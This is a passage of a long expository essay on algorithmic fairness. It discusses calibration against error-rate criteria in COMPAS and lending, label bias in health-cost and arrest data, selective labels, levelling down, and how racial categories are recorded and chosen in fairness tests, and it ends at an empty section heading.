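If researchers sent the committee identical applications under male and female names, they would find no bias. Few people would think that fairness requires giving the men a boost, even though the verdict "qualified" is far more reliable for them. Yet defenders of COMPAS consider this kind of difference unfair when it arises in court. Lippert-Rasmussen finds no relevant difference between the two settings. In his view, it should not matter whether a computer or a committee decides, or whether the decision-maker is the state or a private firm. He concludes that miscalibration need not be unfair if it only reflects different base rates.

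He also turns Long's argument around. An unqualified man might complain that a larger share of the women judged qualified were judged so by mistake. But if he were an unqualified woman, he would have had the same 10% chance of being wrongly judged qualified, so he has no reason to wish he were in the other group.

Hedden can accept much of this. The yes-or-no verdict in the table fails predictive parity, but so does the coin algorithm, and Hedden does not think fairness requires predictive parity for such verdicts. The case is harder when the employer has only the verdict. The employer can then make accurate estimates for both sexes only by treating the same verdict differently for a man and a woman, which many people would call discrimination.

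Hedden recognises this conflict. If the coins had no labels, but everyone knew that those in one room had a 10% chance of heads and those in the other a 30% chance, an algorithm could be calibrated only if it used the room. He suggests that he would then give up blindness to group membership rather than calibration. Someone who thinks the committee in Lippert-Rasmussen's example treats everyone fairly should probably give up calibration instead.

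### Gaps as evidence

Fleisher thinks that every criterion has counterexamples. His counterexample to calibration is a city deciding which houses to clear of lead paint. Clearing a house is cheap and missing one may poison a child, so the city gives every house the maximum score. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead in their homes, so the score means different things for the two groups, but nobody has a reasonable complaint.

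He accepts that violating one of the criteria can still be evidence that a system is unfair, without being what makes it unfair. Similarly, a suspect's fingerprints on a weapon are evidence of guilt, although a murderer can wear gloves and an innocent person can have owned the weapon. Further facts can weaken or outweigh the evidence in either case.

A gap is strong evidence of unfairness only if it is much more likely in an unfair system than in a fair one. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a lender's system is unfair, then finds a gap in false positive rates that 90% of unfair systems would show. If the groups' base rates differ, perhaps 80% of fair systems would show it too, and her estimate should rise only to 53%. If the groups have equal base rates and similar spreads of risk, perhaps 10% of fair systems would show it, and her estimate should rise to 90%.

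The less likely a fair system is to produce a gap, the stronger the gap is as evidence of unfairness. The evidence is strong when the sample is large, the outcome data are reliable, and the groups are alike in what legitimately matters. The same reasoning applies to passing a fairness test. Ordinary training often produces calibrated scores, so calibration is weak evidence that a system is fair.

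Whether a gap is unfair also depends on the purpose of the decision. Fleisher borrows an example from the philosopher Clinton Castro, in which a court gives vouchers for anger counselling to defendants rated at high risk of violence. More men than women get a voucher they did not need. This gap in false positive rates resembles the one in COMPAS, but it hardly suggests unfairness, because the vouchers help the men who get them and protect other people.

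For COMPAS, Fleisher argues that the gap in false positive rates outweighs the evidence from calibration, because the rates track who is harmed by unnecessary detention. However, a serious harm is a reason to investigate a gap, and does not make unfairness a more likely explanation of it. Fleisher's stronger argument is that the difference in rearrest rates is itself evidence of injustice, such as biased policing or unequal economic opportunities, and that an algorithm can make matters worse by passing on the effects of that injustice.

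Long and Hedden could agree that the gap is evidence of injustice somewhere and still deny that the algorithm is unfair. Fleisher rejects this separation, arguing that a system's fairness depends on the society in which people use it. The disagreement is partly about words, but where the injustice lies affects the remedy. If it lies in policing, a developer cannot remove it by changing the score.

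### Moral reasons to compare groups

People who object to gaps between groups do so for different reasons, which support different statistics.

| Moral ground | Statistic it supports | Result for the loan classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity, judged by present merit | True positive rate | No gap: 80% in both groups |
| Compensation for past injustice | Selection rate, adjusted for the effects of injustice | 56% and 44%: a gap to reduce if injustice lowered B's repayment rate |
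| Opposition to subordination | Selection rate across many institutions | A concern if B is a low-status group and other lenders show the same gap |
| Luck egalitarianism | Depends on what people are responsible for | Passes if they are responsible for repayment, fails if not |
| Fairness to individuals only | Calibration, with one cutoff for everyone | Requires the score behind the decisions |

*Relative notions of fairness* distinguishes several versions of equal opportunity. The narrow version requires institutions to judge people by their present abilities, whatever their group. If merit in lending means that a person would repay, repayers in both groups should have the same chance of a loan. If it means a high estimated chance of repaying, one cutoff for everyone is enough, even if true positive rates differ between groups. The broad version requires society to let people of similar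 ability and ambition achieve similar outcomes. Unequal base rates of repayment may themselves show that opportunities were unequal, and a single bank cannot correct that by choosing a different cutoff.

The argument from past injustice begins with why the base rates differ. Suppose some applicants in B are likely to default because employers refused to hire people from their group. If a bank turns them down because they are likely to default, it adds a second disadvantage to the first. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman calls this compounding injustice, and *Relative notions of fairness* suggests that avoiding it may sometimes require less accurate predictions.

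This supports equal selection rates only if injustice explains the whole difference. If it explains half, B's base rate would have been 50% without it. A classifier with the same error rates would then have approved 50% of B, so the target gap would be 6 points instead of the actual 12. Nobody knows precisely how much of the difference injustice explains. A loan is also poor compensation for someone who will default on it, and the bank may not have caused the injustice.

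Opponents of subordination object to social arrangements that keep a group permanently in a lower position, as a caste system does. They need not object to a gap that favours such a group, but the usual fairness criteria treat gaps in both directions alike. They also have reason to look at the total burden on a group. In ProPublica's data, 22% of all Black defendants (805 of 3,696) and 14% of all white defendants (349 of 2,454) were mistakenly labelled higher risk. Long accepts that concentrating such burdens in one group can matter indirectly, because each unnecessary detention may do more harm in a community that already has many.

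Luck egalitarians hold that people should not be worse off because of circumstances beyond their control. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2019), in *Fair Equality of Chances for Prediction-based Decisions*, propose a principle in this spirit. People who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their race, sex or other morally arbitrary traits. If J stands for those features, this requires

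P(benefit | J = j, G = A) = P(benefit | J = j, G = B) for every value j

If the benefit is a loan and repayment justifies it, the formula is equalized odds. If repayment depends mostly on the family a person was born into, a luck egalitarian might say that it doesn't justify any difference in who gets a loan. J then drops out, and the formula becomes demographic parity. The principle can also support calibration, as in the film example, where users with the same score should have the same prospect of enjoying what they watch. Which formula applies depends on what people are responsible for, and that question cannot be settled mathematically.

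One objection to all these grounds is that only individuals can be wronged, since individuals are the ones who apply for loans or go to jail. Hedden doubts that fairness is owed to groups at all, and asks only whether an algorithm is unfair to individuals because of their group membership. On this view, making group totals equal can itself be a wrong, because it may disadvantage someone who had no part in the injustice. The firefighters who lost their promotions in New Haven could make this complaint.

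Defenders of group comparisons can accept that it is individuals who suffer. A rejected applicant usually cannot tell whether her sex affected the decision, but comparing thousands of applications may reveal it. Individuals can also be harmed through their group. *Relative notions of fairness* explains that a practice that marks women as inferior damages the standing even of women who never applied. These points justify measuring gaps, but they do not settle whether an institution may treat one person worse to close them.

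### Levelling down

An institution can also close a gap by making the better-off group worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell have criticised methods of enforcing parity for this reason. Philosophers have long used levelling down as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

In the postcode example, the bank could equalize the true positive rates by refusing loans to about 262 more applicants in A who would repay, but nobody in B would gain a loan. A court could likewise equalize COMPAS's false positive rates by raising white defendants' scores. To match the Black rate in ProPublica's data, it would have to wrongly label about 318 more white defendants as high risk, and the 805 Black defendants already mislabelled would be no better off.

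Fleisher answers that such cases count against one way of responding to the evidence, but that violating the criterion can still be evidence of unfairness. A developer who closes the gap by adding errors for white defendants removes the evidence of a problem without fixing its cause. He therefore trusts the criteria more for auditing a system than for constraining its training.

Egalitarians have further answers to the levelling-down objection. If a bank has money for only 1,000 loans, a loan it withholds from someone in group A can go to someone in group B, so parity moves a benefit without destroying it. Equality may also have value apart from how many loans each group gets, because unequal treatment can express the view that some people matter less. An egalitarian can also hold that levelling down improves equality but still reject it because of the harm it does.

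Mittelstadt and his co-authors propose levelling up by setting minimum acceptable rates for every group. If the bank had to approve at least 80% of repayers in each group, it would need to find more repayers in B, perhaps by using the income data it had ignored, because refusing people in A would not help it comply. But the bank could also meet this minimum by approving everybody, including people whom a default would ruin. A minimum also permits any gap between groups whose rates are above it, which will not satisfy those who object to the inequality itself.

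### Whether the decision is justified at all

Narayanan (2026) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that comparing groups has drawn attention away from a more basic question: whether it can be just to detain people for crimes they have not committed, based on a prediction they find hard to understand or challenge. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, he argues, courts would still be using it to do this. People have long debated whether such detention can be just, and equal error rates would not settle the question.

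Narayanan's second example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists who tested one video interview tool found that digitally adding a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face greatly raised the score. A tool that scored people at random could pass a test of selection rates, but Narayanan thinks it would still do harm by making applicants perform for a machine to get a job. Employers mostly use such tools to fill low-paid positions, so the harm falls on poorer workers, and a test of a single system cannot detect this pattern.

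He calls algorithmic fairness in such cases "a bandage for a bandage", because the software covers up a hiring process that does not work and the fairness audit covers up a fault in the software. In other cases, such as accusations of welfare fraud, the main problem is that people cannot appeal, and equal rates of false accusation across groups would not fix that. Governments have used automated systems to make these accusations, often from flawed data, and a scandal over one such system brought down the Dutch government in 2021.

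Narayanan grants that the fairness movement has brought about some changes, which he credits to public scrutiny and legal pressure. Amazon abandoned a gender-biased résumé screener, and British police changed a risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He also concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reform. He thinks that fairness metrics can help diagnose discrimination, but that developers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy.

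Defenders of group comparisons can reply that asking one question doesn't rule out asking the other. A hospital's screening programme may be well justified and still miss more illness in one group than another, and a general defence of screening doesn't answer the complaint of patients in the group it serves worse. Comparing groups can also force an institution to justify its practices. Under Title VII, a gap in selection rates obliges an employer to show that its test relates to the job, and Narayanan says vendors have avoided providing this evidence. But an audit that only measures the gap doesn't check whether the test relates to the job, and an employer may never have to defend a useless test that selects every group at the same rate.

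## When the recorded outcome is wrong

Demographic parity, with or without a conditioning factor, requires no outcome data. Every other criterion treats the recorded outcome as the truth. A tester who calculates the bank's true positive rate counts as repayers whoever the bank's records list as having repaid. The records can fail in three ways:

- They measure the wrong quantity, such as what a patient's care cost instead of how ill she was.
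- They measure the right quantity, but with errors that are more common in one group.
- They cover only the people selected, such as the applicants who received a loan.

Errors in the group label are a separate problem, which a later section covers.

### How recording errors create or hide a gap

Suppose the tester has an outcome for every loan applicant, but the records wrongly list a quarter of B's true repayers as defaulters, whether or not the bank approved them.

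| Group B | True outcomes | Recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 440 of 1,000 (44%) |
| True positive rate | 320 of 400 (80%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| False positive rate | 120 of 600 (20%) | 200 of 700 (28.6%) |
| Repay among approved | 320 of 440 (72.7%) | 240 of 440 (54.5%) |

The classifier is unchanged, but it now appears to violate equalized odds, because its false positive rate in A is still 20%. The gap in predictive parity grows from 13 to 31 points.

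The same errors can hide a real gap. If the bank approved only 60 of the 600 true defaulters in B, its false positive rate there would be 10%, half the rate in A. But 80 approved repayers would also be wrongly recorded as defaulters, so the measured rate would be 140 of 700, or 20%, and the classifier would appear to satisfy equalized odds exactly.

### Cost in place of need

The best-known case of predicting the wrong quantity comes from US health care. Hospitals and insurers offer patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so many hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose who gets it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product. Unusually, they had its inputs and scores and knew what it was built to predict.

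The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software scored patients on the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year. Judged by cost, it was close to calibrated, but judged by health it was not:

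| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to discrimination and to Black patients' lower trust in the health system. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

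To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a programme without this bias. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of flagged patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which isn't available when the prediction is made.

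The researchers also trained new models, again without race as an input. Among the patients with the highest predicted risk, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. These figures are a better guide to what a new label could achieve than the rise to 46.5%, which *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) wrongly attributes to replacing the label.

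Whether cost was the wrong outcome depends on what the programme was for. Costs are easy to measure, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. Even for that aim, total cost is a questionable target, because such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care.

The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers to test a label that combined health with cost. This label reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

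Another partial remedy is to remove some of the model's inputs. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used a synthetic version of the hospital data to train a model that still predicted cost, but without past costs or demographic variables as inputs. For every programme size they tried, this model identified more high-need patients, and more Black patients, than the model with all the inputs.

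*Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that cost data are still often used to identify high-risk patients. A growing number of medical specialties and institutions have stopped using race in clinical tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), but that change would not have fixed this software, which already ignored race. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit can miss this kind of fault if it begins after an institution has chosen what to predict. They want auditors to ask who chose the target and what alternatives they considered.

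### Arrest in place of reoffending

ProPublica and Northpointe both judged COMPAS by rearrest, which misses anyone who reoffends without being caught. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova calculated how much these hidden reoffenders could change the result in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020). For simplicity, they assumed that police made no false arrests and that the records were complete for Black defendants, so the only errors were in white defendants' records.

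Suppose white defendants in Broward County really reoffended as often as Black defendants, at a rate of 51.4%. About 296 of the 1,488 white defendants with no recorded rearrest must then have reoffended. Nobody knows which risk label those people had, but the two extreme cases set limits on the true rates:

| | White, as recorded | White, if all 296 were low risk | White, if all 296 were higher risk | Black, as recorded |
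|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23.5% | 29.3% | 4.4% | 44.8% |
| False negative rate | 47.7% | 60.0% | 36.5% | 28.0% |
| Reoffended, among higher risk | 59.1% | 59.1% | 93.8% | 63.0% |

If the groups' true base rates were equal and only the records made them look different, both gaps in error rates would remain, and at least one would be wider than it appears. The gaps would then not be just a by-product of different base rates, which is how some people dismiss them. The finding on predictive parity is more sensitive to errors in the records. If 33 of the 349 white defendants labelled higher risk but not rearrested had in fact reoffended, the four-point gap between the groups would close, and if more had, it would reverse.

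The direction of the error can depend on the crime. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. Many researchers therefore prefer to test risk tools against arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion and the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches the mix of offenders that victims report.

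Arrests for violent crimes are also an imperfect measure of offending. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) used police records of about 3.5 million incidents in 16 US states and found that police arrested 56% of white offenders and 42% of Black offenders. The gap was wider for robbery (36% against 19%) than for murder (73% against 67%).

Much of the difference came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 89% of simple assault offenders were Black, and police made an arrest in 26% of cases. In and around Nashville, 57% were Black and the arrest rate was 54%. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The records cover only crimes known to the police, but they suggest that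 arrests may understate violent offending by Black people relative to white people, the opposite of the pattern for drugs. So a tester cannot assume that correcting for arrest bias will lower the estimated risk of Black defendants.

Biased arrest records can also make it harmful to give a model more data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because a larger share of offences there lead to arrest. A model that uses neighbourhood correctly predicts that this person is more likely to be rearrested, but a judge who takes this as a higher chance of crime will wrongly rank them as more likely to offend than the other person.

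Testers can rarely check such assumptions, because nobody has a complete record of crime. They can try a range of assumptions and see whether the test's result changes. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) extends this method to other faults in data, but warns that unrealistic assumptions can create false confidence.

### Outcomes seen only for approved applicants

In the loan example, a real bank would see 480 borrowers repay and 80 default in group A, and 320 repay and 120 default in group B. It would not know whether the 440 people it refused in A and the 560 in B would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects courts, which cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

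The bank can still test predictive parity, which concerns only approved applicants, but it cannot test equal opportunity in the same way. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the gap in true positive rates is always zero in data on approved applicants alone. Everyone in that data was approved, so the true positive rate is 100% in both groups, even if the bank turned away most of the applicants in group B who would have repaid.

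Without further assumptions, the bank can only set limits on its true positive rates. In B, the rate is 100% if none of the 560 people it refused would have repaid, and 36% (320 of 880) if all of them would have. For A, the range is 52% to 100%, so the data are compatible with no gap or a very large one in either direction. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same point about legal compliance, that figures based only on observed outcomes can misstate how well a system performs.

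A common remedy is to train a model on past borrowers and use it to predict whether the refused applicants would have repaid. But refused applicants may differ from borrowers in ways the data don't capture. Suppose the model correctly predicts that 120 of the people refused in A would have repaid, but predicts 140 in B when the true number is 80. The measured true positive rate in B falls to 320 of 460, or 70%, which creates a false gap of 10 points between the groups. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the distortion depends on both the model's error and the share of the group that the bank refused, so the same error rate causes more distortion in a group with more refusals.

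The bank could instead approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it lent to 56 of the 560 in B, about 8 would repay and 48 would default. That would give a rough estimate of the missing outcomes, but the bank would lose money on the defaults. Valdrighi and colleagues' own method encourages some exploration of this kind. In simulations based partly on real data, it was about as fair and effective as a system that knew every outcome.

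### Evidence that depends on injustice

Even a correctly recorded outcome can be troubling to use if injustice makes it predictable. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two systems that direct police patrols. One uses historical crime data to predict where crime will happen. The other uses cameras spread evenly across a city, and searches nearby footage for suspects when someone reports a violent crime. If crime is concentrated in minority neighbourhoods, both systems send more patrols there and expose more innocent residents to stops and police violence, but the predictive system seems less fair.

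Loi and colleagues argue that the usual criteria cannot explain why the predictive system seems worse than the cameras. The city could give both systems the same false positive rate by demanding stronger evidence before acting on historical data, but the predictive system would still seem worse. The objection that it compounds past injustice also applies to the cameras, because past injustice helped determine where the crimes they film happen.

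They propose asking whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence informative about the outcome.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a similar world without it and ask whether the evidence would still be informative.
4. If the evidence would still be informative, it passes. Otherwise it fails.

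One test for data used to predict crime is whether they would also predict it in a just society. Historical crime data fail this test when they predict crime because redlining and segregation left a neighbourhood with poor schools, few jobs and concentrated poverty. Camera footage passes because it would show who was at the scene in any society. Crime data from a busy station also pass, since crowds would attract pickpockets even in a just city.

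On this account, failing the test is a reason to be cautious about using evidence to punish people, but it also supports using that evidence to help them. For example, a city could respond to the same crime data with better street lighting or community mediation.

One objection is that nobody knows what a world without segregation would look like. Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough. Eyewitnesses could surely still report suspects, while postcodes would probably no longer predict creditworthiness. Intermediate cases are harder because the test gives only a pass or a fail, and historical crime data might lose most but not all of their predictive value in a just society. It is also unclear whether patrols count as punishing or helping, since residents of a high-crime area may want more police protection.

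The test can also seem too lenient. In one of Loi and colleagues' examples, a drug works less well for patients with diabetes, which is more common in some communities because of injustice. Diabetes passes the test as evidence because it would weaken the drug's effect in any society. By the same reasoning, low income could pass as a predictor of default even if employers' discrimination caused the low incomes in group B. Someone who objects to compounding injustice would still object to refusing loans on that basis.

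Medical cost would probably pass as well, because it would be better evidence of need in a society with equal access to care than it is now. The hospital software was unfair because Black and White patients with the same costs had different levels of illness. The researchers discovered this by comparing the software's scores with direct measures of health.

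## Race as a category in the data

Few people on either side of the dispute over COMPAS's treatment of Black and white defendants asked who had decided which defendants were Black. ProPublica took its racial labels from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, which classed people as Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Other. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) reports that Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists, did not know how the county had chosen each label. Some police forces ask the person, some copy state records and some rely on an officer's observation. A person's recorded race can differ between records, even within the same jurisdiction.

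### What a race column can record

A woman might describe herself as Afro-Latina, tick "Hispanic" on a form, look white to an interviewer and appear as Black in a police record. All four descriptions can be correct because each reflects a different dimension of race. Hanna and colleagues take a list of these dimensions from the sociologist Wendy Roth and match each to the outcomes it can help explain. The table below adapts this approach to fairness tests and adds ancestry and official records.

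| What the column records | How someone collects it | A test it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An open question, answered in the person's own words | Whether a platform removes more posts by people who identify with a group |
| Self-classification | Boxes on a form | Whether a health programme reaches groups with different disease rates |
| Observed race | Another person's judgement from appearance, name or accent | Whether employers or landlords discriminate |
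| Reflected race | The question "What race do most people think you are?" | Whether people who expect others to see them as Black feel unfairly treated |
| Skin tone | A colour scale | Whether face recognition works equally well for everyone |
| Genetic ancestry | A DNA sample | Whether a genetic risk score is equally accurate for everyone |
| Official classification | A police, hospital or government file | Whether officials treat people differently according to the race on file |

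Using the wrong measure of race can hide discrimination. Suppose a loan officer meets every applicant and approves 56% of those she perceives as A and 44% of those she perceives as B, and race affects her decisions in no other way. If she perceives 10% of self-reported A applicants as B and 20% of self-reported B applicants as A, a tester using self-reported labels will find approval rates of 54.8% and 46.4%. The impact ratio is then 0.85, compared with 0.79 using perceived race, and the officer passes at a threshold of 0.8.

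Face recognition calls for a measure of skin tone rather than race, because cameras and software respond to how a face looks. In their 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru sorted faces by a six-point scale that dermatologists use for skin type. They considered racial labels too unstable and noted that default camera settings suit lighter skin. However, skin tone is a poor substitute for race when testing hiring decisions for bias, since employers also react to names and accents. Racial categories can also hide differences in skin tone. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) cites studies in which schools and the criminal justice system treated lighter-skinned Black Americans better than darker-skinned ones.

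Hanna and colleagues leave ancestry out of their own table because geneticists and sociologists have criticised the use of race to describe it. People who select the same racial category can have very different ancestors, and commercial DNA tests have shown many customers that their ancestry is more mixed than they had assumed. Lenders and employers rarely know an applicant's genetic ancestry, so ancestry is seldom the right label for testing their decisions.

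### How often the measures disagree

Even answers to the same kind of question change over time. Carolyn Liebler and colleagues linked the answers of 162 million people in the 2000 and 2010 US censuses, and found that about 6% had a different race or Hispanic origin recorded in 2010. Some of these changes may have occurred only because another member of the household filled in the form.

Other people's judgements of a person's race vary more. The sociologists Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner studied a long-running US survey in which interviewers recorded each respondent's race. Between 1979 and 1998, interviewers changed their classification of about 20% of respondents at least once. Saperstein and Penner argued that some changes followed changes in social position, such as going to prison or receiving welfare. Critics replied that the two sociologists had mistaken measurement error for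 real change. Benthall and Haynes point to similar results from Hungary, where people of mixed descent are more likely to identify as Roma when they are in economic hardship.

Random errors in recorded race usually shrink the measured difference between two groups, as in the loan officer example, but labels that change in response to outcomes can create or widen a gap. Suppose the bank records race only after its loans have ended, and by then 50 defaulters from A are classed as B. The repayment rate rises from 60% to 63% in A (600 of 950) and falls from 40% to 38% in B (400 of 1,050). The gap grows from 20 points to 25, although no one's repayment has changed.

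No single measure of race is best for every purpose. Hanna and colleagues describe a study by Junia Howell and Michael Emerson that compared five measures. Each gave a different picture of inequality, but a five-category measure of self-identified race explained the most variation in income, housing and health. That result supports using this measure to describe inequality, but it doesn't show that an employer who discriminates acts on self-identified race.

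### The US official categories

Many datasets use racial categories from the US government, which has changed them repeatedly. *Counting Race* (Mandapat et al., 2025) reports that the first census, in 1790, counted free white males and females, "all other free persons" and slaves. In the same year, Congress restricted naturalisation to free white persons, so courts later had to decide who was white. In 1922 the Supreme Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, because he was not Caucasian. A year later it refused citizenship to Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian-born man, ruling that he was Caucasian but not white.

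The rules for classifying Black Americans changed too. The censuses of 1870 and 1880 had a "mulatto" category for people of mixed race, and the 1890 census added "quadroon" for people with one Black grandparent. By 1930 the Census Bureau had settled on the "one-drop rule", under which any African ancestry made a person "Negro". In 1960 it began asking people to identify their own race, so even if a category kept its name, the column now recorded people's own answers instead of interviewers' judgements.

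In 1977 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets statistical standards for federal agencies, issued a common list of five racial and ethnic groups: American Indians and Alaska Natives, Asians and Pacific Islanders, non-Hispanic Blacks, non-Hispanic whites, and Hispanics. Schools, companies and local governments copied the list, and Broward County's labels resemble it. In 1997 the OMB separated Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders from Asians, treated Hispanic origin as an ethnicity rather than a race, and let people choose more than one race.

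The March 2024 revision of the 1997 standard merged the questions on race and Hispanic origin and added a Middle Eastern or North African category, bringing the minimum number of categories to seven. A test using the 1997 categories would have counted an Egyptian American applicant as white, so it could not have detected discrimination against people of Middle Eastern origin as a group. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian et al., 2026) estimates the size of this group at between 3.1 and 5.2 million people, depending on how ancestry, race and other characteristics are counted.

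The OMB gave agencies five years to adopt the new standard and later extended the deadline by six months, to September 2029. In December 2025, Mark Calabria, the government's chief statistician, said the Trump administration had begun reviewing the revision and had not decided the outcome.

Changes in how race is recorded can look like changes in the population. The number of Americans recorded as having two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020, or from 2.9% to 10.2% of the population. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to better question design, coding and processing, as Contreras (2026) reports in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*. A tester who compares impact ratios across those years may be comparing differently defined groups.

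### How fairness researchers choose categories

Researchers on algorithmic fairness do not follow the official list consistently. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, examined 60 papers that discussed race at a leading fairness conference between 2018 and 2020. Of these, 36 formalised racial categories in some way, but 12 of the 36 left the categories abstract, so that a user could substitute any group. The other 24 used 14 different schemes:

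| Type of scheme | Papers |
|---|---|
| Black and white | 11 |
| More than two races | 8 |
| White and non-white | 3 |
| Black and non-Black | 2 |
| Skin tone | 2 |

The numbers add up to more than 24 because some papers used several schemes. None used the exact categories of the US census. Only nine of the 24 gave a reason for their choice, and only three reported how they classified multiracial people. One had a "mixed" category, one put them under "other" and one excluded them.

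Researchers who explained their choice of categories often gave practical reasons. Some kept whatever categories the data came with. Some algorithms accept only two groups, which encourages researchers to use binary categories, and small groups are hard to analyse separately. In one case, the researchers had no data on race or any other sensitive characteristic, so they used the first yes-or-no variable in the dataset as a stand-in. That may be enough to show that an algorithm runs, but not to learn anything about discrimination.

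The sample covers three years of one conference, and a single researcher coded the papers, so the figures may not describe the field today. In *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, Mickel (2024) likewise complains that researchers in later work pay little attention to justifying their categories or explaining how they assign people to them. Abdu and colleagues object that readers usually cannot tell whether a researcher chose the categories for a good reason. They do not want one scheme for every study, because different settings can call for different groups.

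### How merging and splitting change the verdict

Whether a system passes a fairness test can depend on the choice of categories. Suppose group B in the loan example consists of two groups of 500, B1 and B2, which the bank recorded under one label.

| Category | Approved | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 560 of 1,000 | 56% | 1.00 |
| B1 | 170 of 500 | 34% | 0.61 |
| B2 | 270 of 500 | 54% | 0.96 |
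| B1 and B2 merged | 440 of 1,000 | 44% | 0.79 |

With the merged label, B narrowly fails the 0.8 threshold. With separate labels, B2 does almost as well as A, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance (z = 0.7). B1 does far worse (z = 8.0). The merged label also makes the problem easy to hide. If the bank approved 20 more people, all in B2, B's overall ratio would rise to 0.82, but the selection rate in B1 would still be 34%.

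Splitting group A also changes the results, because the impact ratio compares each group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group. If A consists of two groups of 500 with selection rates of 66% and 46%, the new benchmark is 66%. B2's ratio falls from 0.96 to 0.82 and B1's falls to 0.52, though the bank's decisions have not changed. The less-selected half of A now fails as well, with a ratio of 0.70.

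Error rates can hide the same kind of difference. The loan classifier approves 320 of the 400 repayers in B, the same 80% as in A. If B1 and B2 contain 200 repayers each, it might approve 120 in B1 and all 200 in B2. It would then satisfy equal opportunity for A and B while refusing 40% of the repayers in B1 and none in B2. The selection rates of 34% and 54% do not prove that this has happened, because the classifier could produce them with identical error rates in B1 and B2 if about 23% of B1 and 57% of B2 would repay.

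Multiracial applicants present a similar choice. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in B reported both A and B, and the bank approved only 20 of them.

| Treatment of the 100 applicants | Selection rate, A / B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Count them in B only | 56% / 44% | 0.79 |
| Leave them out | 56% / 46.7% | 0.83 |
| Count them in both groups | 52.7% / 44% | 0.83 |
| Count them in A only | 52.7% / 46.7% | 0.89 |

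Three of the four methods raise the ratio above 0.8. Leaving these applicants out removes the people the bank refuses most often. Abdu and colleagues warn that researchers who don't have to disclose their method could choose one that gives the result they want. Fixing the categories before calculating any rates would prevent this.

Hospitals often record both Indian and Chinese patients simply as Asian. In 2023, Rajiv Movva and colleagues used data from about 418,000 emergency department visits to test five clinical risk scores on 26 more specific groups. The scores performed significantly differently for groups within the same broad category, and performance often varied more within broad categories than between them. A hospital that compared only the broad categories could therefore conclude that a score works about equally well for everyone when it does not.

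Finer categories make results less certain because each group is smaller, and with enough groups some will show large gaps by chance. There is also no obvious place to stop splitting, since "Indian" and "Chinese" each cover more than a billion people. It makes sense to split a category when there is reason to expect different treatment of the groups within it, for example because an employer reacts differently to the names common in each group.

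### Race as a relation between groups

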